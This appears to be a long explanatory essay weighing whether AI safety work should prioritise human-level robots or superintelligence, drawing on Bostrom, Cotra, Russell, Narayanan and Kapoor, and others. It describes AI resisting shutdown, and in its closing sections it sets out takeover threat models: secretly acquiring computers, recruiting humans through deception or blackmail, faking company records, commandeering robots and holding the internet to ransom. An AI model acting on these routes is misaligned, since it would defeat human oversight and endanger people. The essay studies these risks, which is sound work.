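# Human-Level Robots or Superintelligence: Which AI Milestones Should Guide Near-Term Safety Work

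## The question and the milestones it compares

AI safety is the branch of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether from accidents, misuse or systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. Much of this work prepares for machines that do not exist yet. There is not enough money, trained people or political attention to address every possible danger, so people in the field have to decide which future machines to prepare for first. Two very different candidates are robots that can do a person's physical work, in homes, factories and armies, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds its makers in thinking.

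Funders, research groups and government offices already make this choice. In 2026 BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work, gave a seed grant to the new Physical AI Safety Institute. In *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), the institute's founders, Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, count at least $7.9 billion raised by start-ups for general-purpose robot control models and another $10.8 billion for humanoid robots, but they find very little research on making such machines safe. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson have since started Convergent Robotics, a laboratory that will try to provoke dangerous behaviour in robots before they reach the public. According to the Australian Government's media release *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the new Australian institute will evaluate emerging AI capabilities. That covers both warehouse robots and hacking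 programs, so the institute's staff will have to choose between them.

### Five milestones

A human-level robot is a machine that can do the range of physical work an ordinary person can do, at a cost that makes it worth using. For example, it could go up a pole to replace a fibre-optic cable, then through a customer's crawl space to connect it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives these jobs as examples of work that still requires people in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his conversation with Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) ranks robots on five levels, much as engineers rank self-driving cars, and the top level is an all-purpose machine that meets a wide range of people's daily needs. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the robot should learn new skills without being redesigned for each task. The definition includes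 cost because, as Lee explains, a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. A firm could give it any job that an employee now does at a screen, such as accounting or legal correspondence. Definitions vary. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Cotra quotes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and speed, each worth 10% of the score, and count 100% as AGI. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because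 they want to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a system could therefore score 95% on such a test and still be unable to control a hand.

Some researchers object to defining AGI by cognitive tasks alone. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults a similar definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because "cognitive tasks" seem to exclude even locomotion, which makes the intelligence hardly general. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that ranking mental work above physical work is a value judgement and that physical tasks seem no harder to test. Both are fair criticisms of the word "general". But a purely cognitive definition is useful for setting priorities because it separates AGI from human-level robots. The drawback is that a company that announces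 AGI may have told its audience nothing about robots.

Automation of AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of the people who build AI. With full automation, a system would read the results of a failed experiment, propose a change to the training method, write the code, run the test and choose the next experiment without an engineer's help. This milestone gets so much attention because it might lead to an intelligence explosion, which is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, argue that a laboratory with AI able to replace all its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times, and that those AI workers could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Their argument assumes complete replacement, which is a much bigger step than an assistant that writes most of the code but still needs people to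 choose the experiments.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in Wikipedia, defines it as an intellect far above the human level in "virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Fritz beats nearly everyone at chess but isn't superintelligent, because it can only play chess. A superintelligent system would outdo the best physicists at physics, traders at trading and diplomats at persuasion.

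Self-sufficient AI is Cotra's term for AI and machinery that could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed it as a clearer target for forecasters than AGI. Her test is whether the AI and machinery could carry on if every human died on the same day. They would have to keep the power stations running, operate robots to mine high-purity quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers and the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings to house the chips.

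### Why the order is open

AI need not reach the milestones above in order, mainly because a robot's body and the AI that controls it are separate achievements. In her exchange with Lee, Cotra points out that manufacturers already produce humanoid robots by the thousands or tens of thousands, and that these robots are not very useful. She leans towards blaming the AI rather than the bodies, and thinks inadequate AI also held back self-driving cars. Lee puts more weight on bodies. He says dancing comes fairly easily to a robot because it is mostly physics, while picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force and a hand full of touch sensors. He also cites the wear on motors and the cost of repair. If AI is the obstacle, better AI could make the existing robots useful quite suddenly, but if bodies are the obstacle, even brilliant AI would not make robots useful without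 years of engineering and factory building.

Connecting a capable language model to a robot is not enough to make it a robot controller. Häon and Stocking describe one common method in *The Case for Physical AI Safety*. Developers take a model already trained on images and text, reassign the least-used symbols in its vocabulary to movements, and train it further on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control. The model keeps some of its general knowledge, but researchers don't understand well how that knowledge combines with the new movement vocabulary.

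AGI, or even superintelligence, could arrive while people still did the physical work. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions, a decade or longer before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable price, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra describes a sequence in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research that yields tiny self-replicating machines, making AI self-sufficient without humanoid robots. The order could also be reversed. Häon and Stocking suggest, while admitting that they are speculating, that scarce data and expensive mistakes will force roboticists to invent the methods that make AI general.

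AI does need something other than people to do the physical work before it can be self-sufficient. Being able to do that work is not enough. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers an AI that could run its own power stations if people let it, but people still run them. Such an AI would not be self-sufficient until people handed over the job.

### Harm, warning and deadline

A milestone can affect priorities because it causes harm itself, signals that something worse is near, or sets a deadline after which preparation no longer helps. People arguing about robots and superintelligence often misunderstand each other because one is thinking about harm and the other about a deadline.

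Robots can injure people before they reach human level. Alt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that hands a knife to a toddler. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists physical harm among the significant risks of AI that acts in the physical world. Product tests, safety standards and liability rules would be needed to address such injuries even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

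A milestone's value as a warning depends on what it reveals about later milestones. Lee calls humanoid robots a canary in the coal mine. If robotics advances quickly and firms still buy few humanoids, he will conclude that specialised machines still need a person for the last one per cent of the job. If humanoids take over a growing share of the workforce, he thinks that share could reach 100% after a decade or so. Humanoid adoption would therefore warn of self-sufficient AI, but it would be a poor indicator of superintelligence, because a program in a data centre could surpass its makers even if nobody was buying humanoids.

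The automation of AI research is the best candidate for a deadline. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to hand more and more of their safety work to AI as it improves. She calls this period "crunch time". According to a summary by her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, none of the companies has committed to moving a specific amount of AI labour from making AI stronger to making it safe, and competitive pressure could be too strong to resist once AI is improving AI. It is therefore worth securing such commitments before crunch time. Other safety work might reasonably wait until then, when AI labour would make it easier, provided that people have found ways to trust the results.

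AI becoming self-sufficient, meaning able to outlive humanity, would not in itself hurt anyone, but it sets a deadline for safety measures. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems that killed everyone before reaching self-sufficiency would also cause their own collapse, and that protection ends at this milestone. The milestone is nearly worthless as a warning because it comes so late. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world, in the sense that people could no longer stop them, while still relying on people for key physical tasks, and she writes that nobody should wait for self-sufficiency before putting safety measures in place. She would rather track how many people the AI population needs as a warning. Her guess for today, which she offers in her exchange with Lee without a calculation, is tens of millions. Once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group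 of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to do the work AI systems still needed from humans.

### From the robot to the mind without a body

People commonly picture dangerous AI as a humanlike robot. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *Rossum's Universal Robots* introduced the word "robot", and its robots destroy humankind. Researchers who worried about intelligence itself formed a separate and much smaller tradition. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would design still better machines and so be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it stayed under control. Early hopes for human-level AI then failed, most of the field turned to narrow, practical programs, and talk of thinking machines came to look disreputable.

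Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) revived concern about superintelligence, arguing that building one would likely be catastrophic by default. The danger Bostrom described came from the machine's intellect, whether or not it had a body. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* presented this idea to a general audience, listing robots among the misconceptions behind headlines about killer machines. It argues that an AI with the wrong goals "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection", because it could outsmart markets, win over leaders, or pay people to act for it. The argument relies on an analogy with humans, who control tigers by being smarter, not stronger, and no experiment supported it at the time.

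The revival provoked a backlash. Kate Crawford of Microsoft called the worry a distraction from discrimination by systems already in use, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In his column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) described two camps, one concerned with long-term superintelligence and the other with near-term problems. He placed robots among the near-term problems, citing excessive violence by military robots and injuries from robots in medicine, factories and transport. He advised tackling both kinds of problem. Research on unwanted side effects, he noted, might keep a military drone from killing civilians now and a stock-trading superintelligence from attacking people later. This advice is sensible for projects that serve both ends, but it gives a funder little help with a project that serves only one, such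 as a crash test for home robots.

Later writers doubted that the two camps disagreed mainly about time. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the perceived gap between the two sets of issues a mistake. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the distinction combined four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A fairly simple robot could therefore have long-lasting effects, for example by changing how armies work. They also revisited a dispute between Bostrom and the researcher Oren Etzioni, who had cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. They noted that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superhuman AI coming soon, and that the two men actually disagreed about how important the safety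 work was and whether anyone could usefully do it yet.

The dispute over resources has continued despite these changes. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially as researchers' resources shrink, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the same complaint about talent, funding and attention as the "distraction argument". The two sides mostly ignore each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety and used a language model to grade how much each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers made a serious attempt to connect the two fields, and 32 attacked the other side. Most technical papers have no reason to discuss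 a neighbouring field, so the 95.4% figure is better evidence of separation than of hostility.

Robots are no longer only a near-term safety concern. Alt and colleagues expect advanced robots to bring physical versions of the existential risks that safety researchers already study in language models, including machines that build copies of themselves. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory, reports that work on aligning AI with human values has dealt almost entirely with chatbots. A funder who backs robot safety today may want to prevent warehouse injuries or human extinction, and these aims call for different projects.

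### Which evidence answers which part

Structural arguments are based on what the milestones are, and they bear on whether the world must prepare for superintelligence even if robots come first. Economic models estimate how fast robots could multiply once they build their own factories, and so how much warning people would get. Measurements and recorded incidents show what machines do now, so they are strongest on present harm and weaker on anything that no machine can yet do. Forecasts supply possible dates, but a date is useful only alongside an estimate of lead time, the time between starting a piece of safety work and having it ready to use. Decision models combine dates with lead times. Laws, company policies and survey experiments show what institutions and the public treat as urgent, but those judgments may be wrong.

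## Why superintelligence would have to be prepared for in any case

The structural argument for preparing for superintelligence does not depend on when robots arrive. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence is feasible, and people are likely to build it.
2. The transition to superintelligence carries a large risk of its own, which preparation can reduce.
3. Human-level robots arriving first would neither prevent the transition nor remove its risk.
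4. People must therefore prepare for superintelligence whatever robots do.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell defends the premise that superintelligence is possible. A report by the AI100 organisation had claimed that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Russell found no evidence for this in the report and asked what evidence could ever show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. As evidence that people are likely to build superintelligence,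 Russell points to the huge resources already going into ever more capable systems.

Russell traces the danger to how engineers build AI. They give a machine a fixed objective, which leaves something out because they cannot list everything people care about. A very capable machine then finds the plan that best serves the objective, and that plan may wreck whatever they omitted. The machine can also work out that it will fail if someone turns it off, so it tries to prevent that, even without a survival instinct. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that it might understand perfectly well and carry on, because avoiding that trouble was not part of its objective. This reasoning applies to one type of design, which Russell wants engineers to replace, and it gives no figure for the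 likelihood of disaster. He calls the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable", which is about as much as the second premise needs.

The third premise is modest and leaves open whether robots would make the transition to superintelligence more or less dangerous. A country whose robots did all its plumbing and farming would still have reasons to want a machine that outdid its best scientists, and people would not have learned from the robots how to write a safe objective for such a machine.

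The argument depends most on its second premise. If the transition to superintelligence were about as risky as the introduction of a new type of aircraft, it would deserve the kind of attention that regulators give to aircraft, and nobody would need to prepare for it years ahead. The premise also includes the claim that preparing beforehand can make the transition safer. If that were false, a funder would do better to spend the money on robots, however large the risk from superintelligence was.

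### Step risk and state risk

The argument follows chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of asteroids. Without any defences, a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from making a change, and it ends when the change is complete. For example, running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

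Bostrom suggests that creating superintelligence might be a step risk if AI went from human level to far beyond it very quickly. The danger would then depend heavily on how people had prepared, and perhaps little on whether the transition took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

The distinction affects the value of delay. People facing a state risk have a reason to get out of the dangerous condition soon. With a step risk, whether to wait depends on what people would do with the time. Bostrom thought the state risk of his own day was low enough that a decade's delay would add little danger, and that people could use the decade to learn how to control a superintelligence. Human-level robots would mostly add state risk. For example, a malfunction might start a war in any year that robot armies exist.

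Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with nanotechnology is the closest model for the third premise. A well-controlled superintelligence could help people manage dangerous nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help them control a superintelligence. People would therefore face the risks of both technologies if nanotechnology came first, but only those of superintelligence if it came first. The same reasoning applies to robots with little change. Bostrom did not conclude that everyone should hurry to build superintelligence, because he expected the transition to become safer over several decades as researchers made progress on control.

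The same chapter can support a stronger policy than preparation. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the separate claims in his case, links the danger of superintelligence to a proposal to slow its development. The link is his principle of differential technological development, which recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Someone who thinks a slowdown is unwise or impossible can still accept the case for preparing.

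Some people dispute that the risks before superintelligence are low. In *Superintelligence 27*, a post from a reading group on the book, Kenzi Amodei starts from the fact that we see roughly ten billion trillion stars but no alien civilisations. She infers that there must be a step between the birth of a star and a civilisation spreading through space that almost nobody gets past. She argues that this step is probably not a hostile superintelligence, since a machine that colonised space would be as visible as its makers. If the step lies in humanity's future, it is more likely to be something that comes before superintelligence. Other members of the group replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising space, and that the known earlier dangers do not look deadly enough to be that step. The step may also lie in the past, perhaps at the origin of life. Amodei's argument is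 a fair reason to reserve some effort for unforeseen dangers, but it gives no particular reason to suspect robots.

### Brain emulations compared with robots

Bostrom worked out the idea of a second transition most fully for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. If emulations came first, people could still go on to develop AI of other designs, which would eventually be more powerful and make emulations obsolete. The world would therefore go through two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to AI. The total risk would be the risk of the first transition plus the risk of the second for a world that had survived the first.

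Bostrom allowed that emulations might change the second risk. They could run faster than people and in far greater numbers, which would narrow the gap between an AI and those trying to control it. A project with a six-month lead and emulations running at 100,000 times human speed could also put fifty thousand years of thought into safe AI before a rival caught up. He concluded that emulations would probably make the later AI transition safer, but he found it very unclear whether that gain outweighed the risk of the emulation transition. He thought the route would appeal only to someone quite pessimistic about how ordinary humans would manage AI.

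Robots, like emulations, would leave the transition to superintelligence still to come, but they need not add any thinking power. A robot that lays cable does not help anyone reason faster about AI safety, so Bostrom's main grounds for expecting a safer second transition do not apply. The software controlling a robot might be capable enough to help researchers study safety, but they could use it without the robot.

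Robots might also bring superintelligence closer. Bostrom calls it "technology coupling" when developing one technology tends to bring about another. He feared that a push for brain emulations would instead produce a cruder AI modelled on the brain, because engineers could copy pieces of the brain without understanding them. Robotics could be linked to general AI in a similar way if, as Häon and Stocking suspect, roboticists will have to invent more general methods. In that case, funding faster progress in robotics to divert engineers from superintelligence could bring it about sooner.

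Engineers supervising millions of robots would still learn a great deal about keeping autonomous machines under control. Bostrom doubted that this experience would help much with superintelligence, because nobody can rehearse an intelligence explosion and the problem calls for foresight and theory. His doubt is most convincing if superintelligence arrives suddenly. If AI improves over many years, engineers will have time to apply lessons from one generation of machines to the next.

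### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers only to show how the two risks combine. Suppose that the period of human-level robots carries a 2% risk of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, and that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of one if humanity gets through the earlier period without one. The chance of avoiding such a catastrophe altogether is 0.98 × 0.80, or 78.4%.

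| Invented case | Robot risk | Superintelligence risk | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 20% | 78.4% |
| No robot risk | 0% | 20% | 80.0% |
| Lower superintelligence risk | 2% | 18% | 80.4% |
| Robots raise the superintelligence risk | 2% | 30% | 68.6% |

Removing all the robot risk raises the chance of passing both by 1.6 percentage points, while cutting the superintelligence risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises it by about 2. Each point of risk removed adds a fairly similar amount, 0.80 points for robots and 0.98 for superintelligence. Superintelligence work can gain more in this example because there is ten times as much risk to remove. A funder would also need to know what each point costs. If robot safety standards were cheap and worked well, while progress on superintelligence was slow and expensive, robot safety could still be the better purchase.

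So far the example assumes that robots leave the superintelligence risk at 20%. If they raise it to 30%, perhaps because a hostile AI could use them for work that it would otherwise need people to do, the chance of passing both risks falls to 68.6%. Undoing that rise would add 9.8 percentage points, while removing the direct robot risk would add only 1.4. Even a rise from 20% to 21.6% would lower the chance of passing both by as much as the robots' direct 2% risk does.

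People would have to prepare for superintelligence in any case, but how to divide the money depends on whether what happens in the robot period changes the risk from superintelligence. If it does not, then based on the numbers, it is better to work directly on superintelligence. If it does, some of the most valuable preparation for superintelligence may be decisions about robots.

The 2% could also change, because the risk from robots is mostly a state risk, which accumulates over time. The figure might represent ten years at 0.2% a year. If superintelligence came fifty years after robots instead of ten, the same yearly risk would add up to about 9.5%, and robot safety would deserve a much larger share of the money.

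### Whether there is a threshold to prepare for

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the second premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, treat it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they deny that any level of capability will bring sudden impacts. They argue that the atomic bomb was a real milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and its effects were immediate, and they expect neither to be true of AGI.

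Part of their case is that AI will change the economy slowly, because firms must first build products with each new method and people must reorganise their work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their factories around it. Safety problems slow adoption further. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer.

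This is good evidence against a sudden change across the whole economy, but weaker evidence against one inside an AI company, which could use its own systems to improve AI long before hospitals or factories adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks there too, such as the cost of computing and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. But they admit that they could be wrong and that AI might speed up its own development without limit. They say the world needs early warning systems for this, and building those systems is a way of preparing for superintelligence.

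Their more important objection depends on a distinction between capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks people set it, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A system's power depends on what people let it do, such as order materials or direct experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they deny that people must eventually lose control, because people can withhold power at any level of capability. Engineers already use methods that would help, such as giving each program only the access its task requires, or installing circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a safety limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the market to reward caution. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has a strong safety culture and the best safety record, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and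 fell behind.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a related objection to Bostrom from Ernest Davis, another computer scientist. Bostrom had argued that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous physical power. Davis answered that Bostrom had ignored the much larger increase that came before it, and that more intelligence need not bring a matching increase in power.

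People may undermine this defence by giving power away without quite deciding to. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if a human must approve every action an AI takes, either the human tends to approve actions without properly checking them or the company loses to a less careful rival. They therefore prefer lighter forms of oversight, but the same competition could weaken those too. They also concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, though they think few real tasks are like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, and if either clearly failed, it would be harder to believe that people using AI can keep up with AI.

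*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seems to imagine company heads deferring to AI on most or all of their big decisions. According to the post, it is hard to see how such systems would fall short of AGI. A chief executive who always took the AI's advice would still have the legal power to refuse it, but would have little practical control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from gradual impacts to the conclusion that AI resembles past technologies, since the impacts might be gradual only at first.

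Narayanan and Kapoor limit their essay in two ways. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without estimating probabilities, and they leave out military AI. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and someone who was 80% sure that AI would turn out to be normal would still have good reason to prepare for the other 20%. Leaving out military AI is a problem because armies may be among the first to give robots dangerous powers. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against drastic policies, which they think would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. That case is weak against audits, access limits and warning systems, which they favour themselves.

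They are also right that a company's announcement of AGI should not by itself trigger any plan. The argument for preparing depends only on there being a period when control over the future may shift, and that period could begin without anyone noticing.

### If the change is gradual

Some people accept that AI will go far beyond human ability but see no reason to prepare specially for superintelligence. They expect dangerous systems to appear well before then, and each generation of machines and rules to shape the next. They think these earlier decisions will determine whether people can control superintelligence when it arrives. A funder who believed this would fund work on the systems of the next few years, including robots.

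Bostrom's wording leaves room for this view, since he suggested that superintelligence might be a step risk if AI improved quickly. A slow transition would be partly a state risk. If it took ten years and each year carried a 2% chance of losing control for good (again, invented numbers), the total risk would be about 18%, nearly as high as the 20% in the earlier example. If it took five years with the same yearly risk, the total would be just under 10%. A gradual transition is therefore not necessarily safe, and its risk would depend partly on how long it lasted.

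Gradualists may well be right that much of the work is on today's systems. But someone who does that work in order to keep control of tomorrow's systems is preparing for superintelligence, so gradualism affects how to prepare more than whether to prepare. The real disagreement is over whether measures that work on weaker systems would keep working on stronger ones. An interview that catches a clumsy liar may fail with an excellent one. If superintelligence behaved differently enough from its predecessors, years of success with them could leave people unprepared for it. As Cotra and Piper argued, change can also be continuous and still fast, and people might have only months to learn from the last few generations before superintelligence.

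If the transition to superintelligence took long enough, human-level robots might arrive partway through it. Decisions about how much farming, manufacturing or fighting to hand over to machines would then help determine how the transition turned out. Multiplying a robot risk by a separate superintelligence risk would make little sense, because people would face both at once.

### Vinding's critique of prioritising AI

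Magnus Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* replies to an essay in which Lukas Gloor urged people trying to improve the future to concentrate on AI. Vinding thinks that most talk of superintelligence confuses two meanings of "intelligence", cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals in general. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would go no faster and power stations would supply no more energy. Cleverer people could improve these machines, but only up to a point. He estimates that most machines and energy technology already reach 15% to 40% of the maximum efficiency that physics allows, so even for the worst of them, efficiency could double only twice. People could build more power stations, but the energy and equipment they already had would limit how fast.

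He also points out that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly stable and even declined a little. He doesn't think AI advances in sudden leaps either. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess in less than a day of practice, but it relied on decades of work on hardware and algorithms, and it drew 72 of its 100 games against an older version of the program Stockfish. AI has since become far more general, so this example has held up less well than the point about physical limits.

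Those limits are a good reason to doubt that software alone could produce runaway economic growth, but a weaker reason to doubt that people could lose control. An AI could take over existing power stations without making them more efficient, much as the leaders of a coup take over a country's existing roads and factories. Vinding finds it extremely difficult to imagine any agent gaining control of infrastructure that so many people run together. That doubt is fair while people run the infrastructure, but human-level robots would weaken it. If thinking achieves little without machinery, machinery that needs no human workers could make a superintelligence powerful. Vinding's critique therefore gives some support to the idea that robots could raise the risk of losing control.

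Vinding's other main argument is that money and people devoted to AI cannot go to other causes, including some that nobody has thought of yet. He agrees that high-stakes outcomes are worth preparing for, but he wants more research into what those outcomes are and how likely they are. The argument in premises does not answer this objection, since it shows only that superintelligence deserves some preparation, not how much. The first few researchers in a neglected field may also achieve more than the next few in a crowded one. Häon and Stocking found very little research on robot safety, which is a reason to spend some money there.

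### Handling it eventually and handling it first

Someone could accept all three premises and still put robots first. The premises imply that people must deal with superintelligence eventually, but not that they must do so before anything else. A family that has to save for retirement still repairs a leaking roof this month. If household robots are about to go on sale, testing them now could prevent injuries, and delaying some of the work on superintelligence by a year might do no harm.

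The usual argument for preparing now is that some of the work takes a long time. Russell imagines that astronomers discover a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take. The example shows that a distant danger can be urgent, so seeming far off is not enough reason to dismiss superintelligence. But astronomers would know the asteroid's path and arrival date, whereas nobody knows when superintelligence will come or what kind of system it will be, so some early work could turn out to be useless. Russell's example supports an early start on slow work that would help with many kinds of system, but it does not justify neglecting a robot hazard that people could fix this year.

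## Arguments for putting robots first, and the replies

A funder can accept that preparing for superintelligence is necessary and still want to deal with robots first. The most familiar reason is that an AI in a data centre cannot lift, build or shoot, and robots would let a hostile AI do these things. Other reasons concern human extinction, coups by human leaders, and the possibility that AI cannot become fully general without a body.

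### Hands for a hostile AI

Today's AI depends on people for nearly every physical task, including supplying its electricity, replacing its broken chips and guarding the buildings where it runs. If it turned against them, they could cut the power. Robots could take over those jobs, and millions more could work in homes, factories and armies, all receiving software updates over the internet. An AI that seized control of them could then act physically all over the world, and it could use some of them to keep engineers from cutting the power. Robots could also speed up a weapons programme by doing some of its physical work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and a cleverer designer would still have had to find materials, run tests and set up factories.

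*Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?*, a question about artificial superintelligence (ASI) posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which trillions of robots spread through society before AGI arrives. The robots might make takeover much easier, but a superintelligence might have so many other ways to win that they would add almost nothing. The author had found "scarcely anything" on the problem and asked readers for good discussions of it. Bostrom and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued that AI could take over without robots, but that does not settle how much robots would add to the risk.

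An example with invented numbers shows why the two claims differ. Robots could raise a hostile superintelligence's chance of success by at most 10 percentage points if it would succeed 90% of the time without them, but by up to 70 points if it would succeed only 30% of the time. Robots might also affect whether it tried at all, since an AI that expected to lose would have reason to wait.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity even if it were no smarter than people. He considers only whether AI systems would succeed if they attacked, not why they would attack. His example is an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used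 to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, for instance by trading on financial markets, and rent computers to run more copies.

People could still switch off the servers they knew about, but Karnofsky replies that AI systems could acquire others in secret. They might use deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment later to recruit human allies, who would rent buildings and computers in their own names. They might also fake a company's records to appear to be doing profitable work while using its machines for their own plans. From there they could recruit more people, develop weapons and grow strong enough that governments hesitated to attack. Karnofsky compares the danger to a huge population of skilled people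 on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

Human helpers might even do delicate work under an AI's direction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that Tactus, a touch technology Meta's researchers are developing for textiles, has "the makings of a scifi takeover" when combined with an autonomous AI agent.

However, a front man hired by an AI can change his mind or go to the police, and a government can freeze the accounts the AI pays him from. Several hundred million new office workers might also find little useful to do in their first year, however skilled they were. Karnofsky expects that companies will, by default, give AI control of large numbers of robots and weapons, and he suggests that AI systems could help to manufacture robots with hidden back doors. He does not think the danger strictly requires any of this, but an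 AI that already ran an army's drones would have an easier task than one that had to recruit strangers online.

Some people think humans would win regardless. In the debate *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman tells Liron Shapira that people could "easily, trivially" defeat a data centre full of Einsteins. If a company lost control of its AI, he suggests, the president could order a drone strike. Shapira answers that a billion minds running at ten times human speed could take over the world. Korman's confidence depends partly on people controlling the physical world, so he would have less reason for it if the same AI flew the drones or robots guarded the data centre.

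Switching off an AI could also do too much harm, even if it had no robots. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, Stuart Russell told a summit that AI systems might take over the internet to stop people from shutting them down. He estimated that turning off the internet to regain control would cost tens of trillions of dollars and might kill thousands or millions of people as supply chains collapsed. The AI would in effect be holding people to ransom, and could do so without robots because so much of the economy already runs through computers.

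Christiano helped invent the training technique that made ChatGPT possible and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk at roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a model or a set of past cases from which to calculate one.

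Christiano's second lecture covered the advantages that AI systems might have over humanity in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he expects increasingly powerful AI to be able to commandeer robots and other real-world infrastructure. But the takeover he describes could begin without robots. In *Експерт от OpenAI*, an account in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, AI systems first gain control of one company, then spread through the internet, capture other organisations and win people over. Three years is also very little time for human-level robots to spread, so most of the risk that worries Christiano probably does not depend on them.

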